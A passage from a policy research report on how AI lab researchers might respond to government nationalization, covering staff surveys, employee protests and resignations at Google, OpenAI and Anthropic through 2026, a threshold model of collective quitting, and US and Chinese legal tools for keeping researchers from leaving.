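The 31% could be too low as a forecast for a nationalized lab. Fewer than one in five of the PhDs had ever heard from a government recruiter, so many were judging jobs they knew little about. A nationalized lab would also have colleagues, computers and research projects that an ordinary agency can't offer. But the figure could also be too high, because people who would consider a job may not accept it, and the question covered all government work, most of which is not secret. International graduates, who made up 43% of the sample, were less likely to consider government jobs, and many could not get a security clearance.

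No survey has measured how many more people secrecy would deter. In the CSET survey, clearance rules and limits on publishing were common complaints, though fewer people chose them than discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. Clearance requirements most bothered people who felt positive about defense projects. Only 6% of those with negative views picked clearances as a drawback, probably because they had bigger objections. A government that classifies AI work could therefore lose some of the researchers who support its aims.

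An increased foreign threat would win over few opponents of Pentagon projects. Among people already positive about these projects, 40% said an increased threat to the United States would make them more willing to take part, compared with 9% of those who were negative. Justifying a government takeover by pointing to a rival state's progress would mainly strengthen the commitment of people already inclined to stay.

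### Changes since the older surveys

Military work has become much more common at AI companies since 2021. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge researchers to refuse military funding and collaboration. They describe companies that now announce military partnerships they once kept quiet, and cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. Google gave up Project Maven after protests in 2018 but signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) judges that Google's employees now have limited leverage.

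The spread of military contracts could have made the remaining staff more accepting, since some objectors will have left and new hires knew about the contracts when they joined. It could also have hardened opposition among people who tolerated military work while it was rare. In 2020 Aiken, Kagan and Page treated a headset for soldiers as a typical military AI project. A frontier lab's staff would now be deciding whether to give a government control of systems that can do much of their own research, so the older survey answers may not apply to them.

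### What a useful survey would ask

A better survey would describe a specific takeover and ask people to predict their own behavior. One question might read, "The government buys your company next month. Your pay and manager stay the same, but you need a security clearance and can no longer publish. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you will still work there in a year?" Other respondents would see versions with lower pay, a contractor in charge, or a switch from defensive research to weapons. The survey would also ask people who expected to leave what might change their minds.

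A survey should randomly select technical staff from the frontier labs' complete staff lists, with extra respondents from small teams that would be hard to replace. It should also include people who hold job offers from the labs. An independent group should collect the answers so that neither managers nor officials could identify anyone. The group would need to record respondents' citizenship, seniority and the approximate value of their vested shares.

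The survey would have to be far larger than CSET's experiment. The researchers would need nearly 400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who would stay. A lab with 2,000 technical staff, half of whom replied, could support only two versions, so several labs would have to take part or each person would have to judge more than one scenario.

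Even good answers would only be stated preferences. The survey team could test them by following the same people through a smaller change, such as their lab's first classified contract, and comparing who said they would resign with who did. The survey would need to begin well before any takeover was likely. If a government commissioned it while planning a takeover, staff would learn of the plan from the questions, and some would start looking for other jobs.

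## Collective threats to quit at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. He was back within five days. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon anyway. Cases like these show better than surveys what AI staff do when they object to a decision. However, only the OpenAI employees collectively threatened to quit. The other cases were petitions, and a few people resigned when they failed.

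The table counts only departures that someone has publicly tied to the dispute.

| Case | Demand | Signers | Threat to quit | Known departures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Cancel Project Maven | About 4,000 | No | About a dozen | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Replace the board, reinstate Altman | Over 700 | Yes | Four on the first night, who returned | Altman came back |
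| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | No | At least one, from OpenAI | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 | No | At least four by October | Google signed |

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-imagery program. According to press reports at the time, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

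The contract was small by Google's standards, so giving in cost little money, though defense officials harshly criticized the company. The program continued after the protest, with Amazon and Microsoft taking over the work (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Employees had won a ban on weapons and surveillance in Google's principles, but managers could change the principles without asking them, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban.

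### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day, and three senior researchers resigned that night. Investors led by Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The talks stalled on Sunday, and the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.

Microsoft then gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced at 12:17 on Monday morning that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join his company, and news of the staff's threat to quit followed at 6:49, according to the timestamps in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. The signers said they might follow Altman to his new team at Microsoft, Fortune (2023) reported. A timeline by Neuron Makers shows the signatures passing 500, 650 and then 700 that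 day. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman puts the final share at about 95% of employees. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted to fire Altman as a board member.

Altman and Brockman returned under a largely new board. The staff got nearly everything they wanted, but one of the old directors stayed and Altman had to wait for his board seat. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we cannot know how many people would have moved to Microsoft. Signing was easy once most colleagues had signed, and not signing may have felt risky if Altman was about to return.

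*OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reported experts' warnings that people might still leave after Altman's return. Sutskever left in May 2024, and several safety researchers also left that year. People on the losing side can therefore leave after a threat succeeds, and a count taken in December 2023 would have missed these departures.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

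In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal strikes without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to drop them.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut off its sales to military suppliers. The first threat came close to state control of a frontier AI lab. But even if the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards, the company's researchers could have resigned.

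Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on Thursday. The administration then canceled the company's government contracts and applied the supply-chain label, which it had used only against foreign companies. It did not invoke the Defense Production Act. On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits. A federal judge in California blocked most of the blacklisting that month and ruled it illegal in August, but an appeals court in Washington left a second designation in force. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

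Anthropic's employees did not need to threaten to resign, because their managers had already refused. So the dispute does not show how many employees would have stayed under a government order. It showed other companies that they could lose their military business and spend months in court if they refused.

### The letters of February and the court brief

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided." They asked their leaders to keep refusing demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The letter's organizers did not work for any AI company, but they verified that each signer was a current employee of Google or OpenAI.

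News reports give very different totals because people kept signing the letter. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 666 for February 28, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. Nolan reported nearly 900 by March 10, and the highest published count, in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, is nearly a thousand. The final number was probably just under 1,000. Cooperation on this scale between rivals' staff is unusual, but the total is well under 1% of Google's workforce.

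A separate coalition of unions and activist groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft also urged the companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and demanded openness about their contracts with immigration agencies. Workers at Google therefore had two public letters in one week, with overlapping but different requests.

On the Friday of the deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said the agreement respected those lines, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Two OpenAI researchers publicly criticized the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics since November 2024, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." Nolan reports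 that "at least one staffer" resigned, so others may have left quietly.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then signed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The judge later cited harms described by Anthropic's outside supporters, including a chilling effect on discussion of AI safety. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures, along with memories of Project Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. The brief, signed by about 30 people with relevant expertise, may have had more effect than an open letter signed by a thousand.

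### Alexander Turner's attempt to win over one executive

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought Google would ignore another petition or even the resignation of 100 ordinary research engineers. He reasoned that a few star researchers were much harder to replace. He settled on Dean, who co-led the Gemini models and had publicly criticized the government's immigration raids. Dean had also signed a 2018 pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

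Turner first wrote to Dean in February about Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. Dean suggested that he email Pichai and the heads of DeepMind and Google's cloud business. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner. When the Pentagon's ultimatum became public, Turner posted a call to stand with Anthropic in an internal discussion channel. He then privately asked the colleagues who had reacted with hearts to sign a petition to Dean. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures, and Turner later counted about 250. He also got several senior employees to indicate that they would confront Pichai if Dean did.

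Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would have barred Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without human control, and required a review body appointed by the chief scientist to examine military contracts. Google could still have sold the Pentagon missile defense and logistics. At the lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take this up. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never told him whether they had evaluated it.

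This is one participant's account, and Turner does not reveal what Dean said at lunch. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because the eventual contract contained no binding limits. The inference is reasonable, but Pichai could also have heard such a threat and decided that Dean was bluffing. Hassabis has defended working with governments by arguing that the world has become more dangerous. Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest on February 11 after an internal ethics review, so its managers did sometimes turn down military work.

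### The April letter and the resignations

In late April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter to Pichai asking Google to refuse all classified work, because employees could not know how the military was using their models in such work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* gave an earlier count of over 560, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. "We know that these systems can centralize power," the employees wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line.

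Within about a day, news broke that Google had signed. The contract let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and required Google to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. It included a non-binding statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it gave Google no veto over lawful operations. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

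Turner resigned without another job. When he published his account, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's platform security. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation in June.

Others followed slowly. In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had stopped working the day after the April deal, six months before she quit, by combining sick leave with vacation days. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces a BBC report that several people had recently left DeepMind or were leaving over military work. One employee who stayed told the BBC that "a lot of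 people have left" over the change in DeepMind's ethics, but gave no number.

That makes four named people by late October. Even if the true number were ten times as large, it would be less than 7% of the April signers, far below the 31% in Zhang and colleagues' survey who said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. Google's contract, however, did not commit it to building such weapons.

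Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticize Google for the rest of her life and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google says it has confidential channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. A DeepMind employee expected that many people who had joined for the original mission would leave and that early-career researchers would replace them, in "a changing of the guard." If so, Google's managers could wait for opposition to decline rather than give in to it.

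### Influence and dismissals at OpenAI

By October, OpenAI researchers had won several arguments without threatening to quit en masse. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favored the AI industry after some researchers openly criticized it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the reversal. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that an OpenAI investor said AI companies had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

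Researchers may be getting too much credit for these changes. Public opposition to AI was growing, safety incidents had drawn scrutiny, and executives had their own reasons to help write rules that seemed inevitable. OpenAI told Curi that its positions were driven by how fast its technology was progressing. But a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, which suggests that officials already saw its staff as an obstacle in negotiations.

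Staff at other labs also spoke up. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs. "Pacing the Frontier," a July request for government help in slowing AI, put less pressure on management because the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to a list by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

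OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the firings on October 1. OpenAI gave the Journal a statement for that story. Some reports date the firings to October 9, but that is when OpenAI posted a second statement on X, after the three had published a letter about their dismissal.

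OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three disagree. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge who is right, but even a justified dismissal can make colleagues more cautious if they can't tell what the offense was.

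### A threshold model of quitting

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of how people join riots and strikes. It also fits resignations. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must leave before that person will. Person *i* quits if

number of others who quit ≥ tᵢ

Someone like Turner, who would leave alone, has a threshold of 0. Someone with a threshold of 8 might share his objections but have a mortgage, or fear being the only one to give up unvested shares. Each departure can meet another person's threshold and lead them to leave too.

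Suppose a project depends on ten researchers, each with a threshold, the number of colleagues who must quit before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The researcher with a threshold of 0 leaves first, and the two with thresholds of 1 follow. With three gone, the researchers with thresholds of 2 and 3 leave, which makes five, and then the two with thresholds of 5 leave. With seven gone, those with thresholds of 6 and 7 leave, and then the last one does, so the whole team quits although only one was willing to go first.

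The company then offers a retention bonus to one of the two researchers with a threshold of 1, who agrees to stay whatever happens. Four people leave and the departures stop there, because the next researcher would leave only after seeing five. If both researchers with a threshold of 1 accept bonuses, only the first person leaves.

The group can respond with a pledge to leave together, so that nobody has to wait for the others. This works if only one person has taken a bonus, because each of the other nine can count on eight others. But if both have accepted, the pledge fails. Each of the eight people remaining can count on only seven others, so the researcher who needs eight drops out. That leaves seven people, and the one who needs seven others drops out because only six remain. This continues until only the first person is left.

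| Bonuses accepted | Leave if people go in turn | Leave if people pledge together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 4 | 9 |
| Two | 1 | 1 |

The thresholds are invented, and a group with different thresholds could be much harder to break up. But the example shows why a manager need not buy off the angriest person or most of the group. Turner worried that Pichai could offer senior employees perhaps $15 million each to stay, and that the rest would lose confidence in one another after a few accepted. In the example, two such bonuses would keep nine of the ten researchers for $30 million.

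Turner's answer was to make the coalition as small as possible. If Dean's departure alone could cripple Gemini, Google would have no group to divide. The plan's weakness was that it depended entirely on the choice of one wealthy executive who seemed to like his job.

People also have to guess each other's thresholds for quitting. "We Will Not Be Divided" said that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." But a signature on the petition showed only that someone agreed with it, and half the early signers were anonymous. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, the staff could watch nearly all their colleagues sign a threat to leave.

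### Why OpenAI's staff succeeded and Google's did not

Microsoft's offer did the most to lower OpenAI employees' thresholds for joining the threat to quit. An employee who left could expect to work with the same people, under the same leader, at a company with plenty of computing power. Google's researchers could also find excellent jobs, but they would have had to apply separately, and no employer publicly offered to hire them as a team. By May most of the obvious rivals, with the main exception of Anthropic, had also signed Pentagon agreements.

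Money also gave OpenAI's employees a reason to join the threat and Google's employees a reason not to resign. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman had not returned, so joining the threat could protect their wealth. A Google employee who resigned over the Pentagon contract gave up unvested shares, and a successful protest would not have made those shares more valuable.

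The OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive, so everyone would be able to see whether the board had fully met their demand. At Google, some employees asked for two red lines, others wanted no classified work at all, and Turner wanted enforceable contract terms. Google's managers could agree to unenforceable wording about human oversight and say they had listened.

Finally, OpenAI's board needed its staff far more than Google needed the signers of the April letter. Almost all of OpenAI's staff and its main investors opposed the four directors, one of whom had joined the staff's side. If everyone had left, the board would have controlled very little. Google could have lost every signer and kept well over 99% of its workforce, though losing the senior DeepMind researchers among them would have hurt Gemini. Google also faced pressure from the Pentagon, which had just shown what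 it would do to a company that refused.

The last point also helps explain why Google's staff did better in 2018. They also had no job offer from a rival and no financial reason to protest, but there were several times as many of them, the contract was small, and nobody was threatening to blacklist Google if it withdrew.

### The same threat against a government

After a takeover, staff would have more trouble finding an employer ready to hire them all. Another private lab might want to, but hiring hundreds of people away from a national security program would risk the treatment that Anthropic received. A cautious rival would probably recruit individuals quietly, which would not give the rest of the staff the assurance of a job that Nadella's announcement gave OpenAI's employees.

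Employees' shares could help them organize before a takeover but would matter less afterward. If employees expected the government to cancel their shares, they would have a common financial reason to resist, as OpenAI's staff did. The government could remove much of this motive by paying fair compensation at the start. It could also offer bonuses to a few key people, if Congress allowed it to pay them enough.

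If the state suddenly seized a company, the staff would have a clear demand: return it to its owners. If the state took control gradually, employees would have to agree on which new rule to resist, and in 2026 they could not agree on which military uses to refuse.

The researchers' strongest advantage would be that the government needs them, at least until AI can do most of their work, but this depends on what the government wants. Losing a lab's best people could defeat the purpose of seizing it to build weapons faster than a rival state. If officials seized the lab because they thought AI was advancing too fast, a mass resignation would help them slow it down. Officials also don't answer to investors who lose money every day the lab stands idle, whereas OpenAI's board effectively did.

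State control would also make it harder to organize a collective threat to quit. Staff in separate, classified projects could not easily learn who else was ready to leave, and an open letter describing their objections might be a crime. Employees would have to do most of their group bargaining before the secrecy rules applied to them, perhaps in the few days between the announcement of a takeover and the first clearance forms.

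## What governments can do to stop researchers from leaving

If the US government expected many of an AI lab's staff to resign, it might try to stop them, but its legal power to do so would depend on what they planned to do next. They could almost certainly quit, and under present law they could usually join another American lab. Taking controlled technology to a foreign employer can already be a crime, but the government can enforce that law far more easily against someone who copies files than against someone who remembers how the technology works.

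### Quitting

The US government could make researchers repay a retention bonus if they left early, but it could not force them to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that Alabama used to prosecute workers who left a job after taking an advance on their wages. If an employee breaks a contract by leaving early, a court may award damages, but it will not order the employee back to work.

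Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, and Congress has sometimes aimed it at particular professions. A 1950 law let the armed forces draft doctors and dentists who were too old for the ordinary draft. Congress could in theory draft AI researchers and assign them to a laboratory, as the Army assigned soldiers to Los Alamos. But the power to draft anyone lapsed in 1973, so Congress would have to pass a new law, and singling out a few thousand employees of private companies would bring immediate lawsuits.

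Even in the Second World War, the United States did not make it a crime for civilians to quit their jobs, but the War Manpower Commission made it hard for them to get another one. In 1943 its rules covered about 27 million workers in essential industries, and someone who quit without a release generally could not take another essential job for 60 days. A man who quit could also lose his draft deferment. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 1945 to hold workers in essential jobs by law, but the Senate rejected the final version that April, when the war in Europe was nearly won. A modern government could copy the commission's method by refusing contracts to any AI company that hired people from a nationalized lab without permission.

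### Working for a rival at home

Many employers use non-compete agreements, in which staff promise not to join a rival for a time after leaving. California, where most frontier labs are based, has refused to enforce these agreements against employees since 1872, but Congress could override that state law. A 2022 federal law already bars many former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave.

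Michigan's experience suggests how much such a rule might achieve. The state began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less often, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that the change also drove inventors, especially those whose work was most influential, to leave Michigan for states without enforcement. If the United States adopted a national non-compete for AI researchers, the researchers would have to go abroad to escape it.

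Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can forbid someone to use a former employer's secrets, but it can't bar them from a job merely because of what they know. Prosecutors have the strongest cases when someone has copied files. In January 2026, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for copying confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems. A researcher who remembers that a certain training method failed may also know a trade secret, but a former employer would struggle to prove that the researcher had used it.

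State control would add secrecy duties that last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government had not claimed in court that it contained secrets. A researcher who had done classified AI work could still join a private lab but could not tell new colleagues about that work. If the government classified most frontier methods, these duties could work almost like a non-compete, because the researcher might be unable to do similar work outside an approved laboratory.

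### Taking knowledge abroad

American citizens can leave the country without an exit visa, but they need a passport, which the government can revoke on national security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Immigration regulations also let officials stop a noncitizen from leaving if they believe the person is likely to disclose defense information. Officials used similar powers to keep Qian Xuesen in Los Angeles for five years.

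Export controls on know-how apply to conversations abroad as well as to deemed exports, which are disclosures to foreign nationals at home. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But the controls cover only listed technologies and certain forbidden uses, not published research or general skill. To enforce them, officials would also have to find out what someone had said in an office abroad.

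The president can go further in a declared emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A president could use it to forbid Americans to work for a named foreign lab. But it exempts ordinary travel expenses, so it would be a poor tool for keeping researchers in the country.

### The 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking

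The United States has applied a rule of this kind to a whole industry. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. US persons included citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone physically in the United States. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that the rule applied even if the work involved no American goods or technology. Earlier limits of this sort had mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction.

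Companies reacted within days. American toolmakers withdrew their support staff from virtually all the affected Chinese plants, according to WITA, a trade policy association. Mezha.Media reported that the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura had suspended their American employees from such work. The employers pulled these people out to avoid breaking the law, so the employees had not made the decision themselves.

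The choice was harder for senior staff of Chinese chip companies, many of whom had been born in China, become US citizens while working in America and then returned. Gordon (2022) estimated in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could force hundreds of executives to choose between their job and their citizenship. The Wall Street Journal identified 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed companies.

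Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many left. An analysis in Semiconductor Digest described mass withdrawals and resignations at memory-chip makers such as YMTC and CXMT but gave no number. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, reported that many had resigned. TechSpot later reported that the rule would probably affect fewer people than first feared, because the US government was letting some Americans stay. Others reportedly gave up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, chairman of the toolmaker AMEC and one of the best-known people affected, had done so by 2025 and kept his job.

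Visiting engineers left quickly under the rule, probably because their employers could give them other work. The rule had less effect on people whose careers and homes were in China. A similar rule for AI would apply to American researchers in any country. Foreign researchers on temporary visas have the most reason to leave, but the rule would stop applying to most of them once they left the United States, because they would no longer be US persons.

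### Whether a whole company could leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a company and its staff from moving abroad before a takeover. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. Taking its own chips abroad would count as an export, which the president can forbid. Smuggling them out would be hopeless, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier company would need to move millions.

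A company that left its chips behind would need new ones, and the US government could threaten any manufacturer that sold to it, since chipmakers depend on American equipment and software. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could freeze the company's funds, and major international banks would avoid it for fear of losing access to the United States. Taking the weights would be illegal, and it would be hard to hide because people would notice a powerful model that appeared abroad without a long training run. The president could take these steps against a company without a vote in Congress, but would probably need one to seize it. Redwood Research therefore expects a president could trap a company in the country some time before nationalizing it.

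The argument is convincing for companies but much less so for their staff. Even on this argument, individuals could probably leave with their own money. It also depends on an assumption, made without evidence, that what they remembered would not be enough to compete with American labs. A team joining a foreign lab that already had chips would not need to move any hardware.

### China's limits on travel by AI staff

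China has gone further than the United States in restricting travel by AI researchers, though much of what is known comes from anonymous sources.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press report |
| March 2025 | Travel limits for some DeepSeek staff | Press report; unclear who ordered them |
| March 2026 | Two founders of Manus barred from leaving China | Press report |
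| April 2026 | Meta ordered to undo its purchase of Manus | Official order |
| May 2026 | Top AI staff at private companies need approval to travel | Press report |
| July 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval | Press report |

China's 2025 advice that AI leaders avoid travel to the United States came from officials in technology hubs and was not a formal ban (GZERO Media, 2025). *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that the officials feared travelers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

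The case of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, was more serious. It had moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about investment rules and told them they could not leave. The government has publicly confirmed only its order to undo the sale. TechNode reported that by September Manus was operating independently again under its founders.

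In May Bloomberg reported that researchers and executives doing important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. China had long restricted travel by officials and managers of state companies, but applying such limits to private companies was new. In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, stresses that this was not a total ban and that its scope was unclear.

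The published regulation is narrower than these reports suggest. It took effect on September 15 and lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). It sets no maximum length for a ban, and officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the rules, write that a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough for a ban, and that the regulation creates no new system of exit approval. So if AI staff need permission for every trip, that requirement must rest on some other law or on unpublished instructions. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will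 learn how broadly China uses the power only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

No public figures show whether the limits have kept people in China, and the limits may encourage some to leave sooner. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that founders may now set up their companies abroad from the start. Ambitious students could likewise take a first job overseas, before their work becomes important enough to restrict.

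### Visas

The 60-day limit on H-1B workers who resign gives the United States its own hold over foreign staff. But they can move to a rival as soon as it files a petition, so the visa ties them more to sponsored work in the country than to one lab. A government that controlled a lab could make such moves much harder by rejecting petitions from the lab's rivals.

Waiting for permanent residence also keeps people in their jobs, since changing employers can mean repeating part of the application. The economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found that voluntary job changes among skilled visa holders rose sharply once they received permanent residence. A government could offer fast permanent residence to researchers who stayed for several years, but many might leave after that.

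Threatening people's visas can also drive them out. It can deter students from coming at all, as can worsening relations with China. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. If Li is right, tighter visa rules would mostly keep out people a lab might want to hire in five years.

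### Whether people held in place do good work

Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, said of Chinese efforts to keep AI talent that "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). A law can keep researchers at work, but nobody can tell what ideas they are holding back, as was the case with Lev Landau.

There is little experimental evidence. On Amir and Orly Lobel paid people online to do short tasks and told some of them that they would be barred from similar paid tasks afterward. Of those restricted, 61% gave up, compared with 41% of the others, and the restricted group made more mistakes in a dull number-searching task. The restriction seemed to make little difference in a more creative word task. This casts some doubt on the assumption that creative work suffers most, though a few minutes of word puzzles is a poor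 model of a research career.

History also offers strong evidence that captives can do original work. Soviet prisoners designed successful aircraft, and Pyotr Kapitsa did important physics after the state refused to let him return to Cambridge. Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, at the end of the Second World War and put him to work on uranium enrichment. He and other captive scientists developed a gas centrifuge whose descendants still enrich much of the world's uranium. The Soviet Union let Zippe go in 1956 but kept his notes, and he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia. Many captive scientists had an absorbing problem and hoped that solving it would get them released. An AI researcher who was free to resign would have less reason to put up with the same treatment.

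## Where researchers leaving a government-controlled AI lab would go

Where researchers would go depends mainly on how many labs the state controls. If the US government took over one frontier AI lab and left the others private, most researchers who quit could find similar work nearby, at a company that was probably already trying to hire them. If it took over every lab, they would have to choose between a start-up, a university, a different industry, retirement and another country. Most would probably stay in the United States either way, but emigration would be much more attractive if no private American lab remained.

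### Moves between labs in 2025 and 2026

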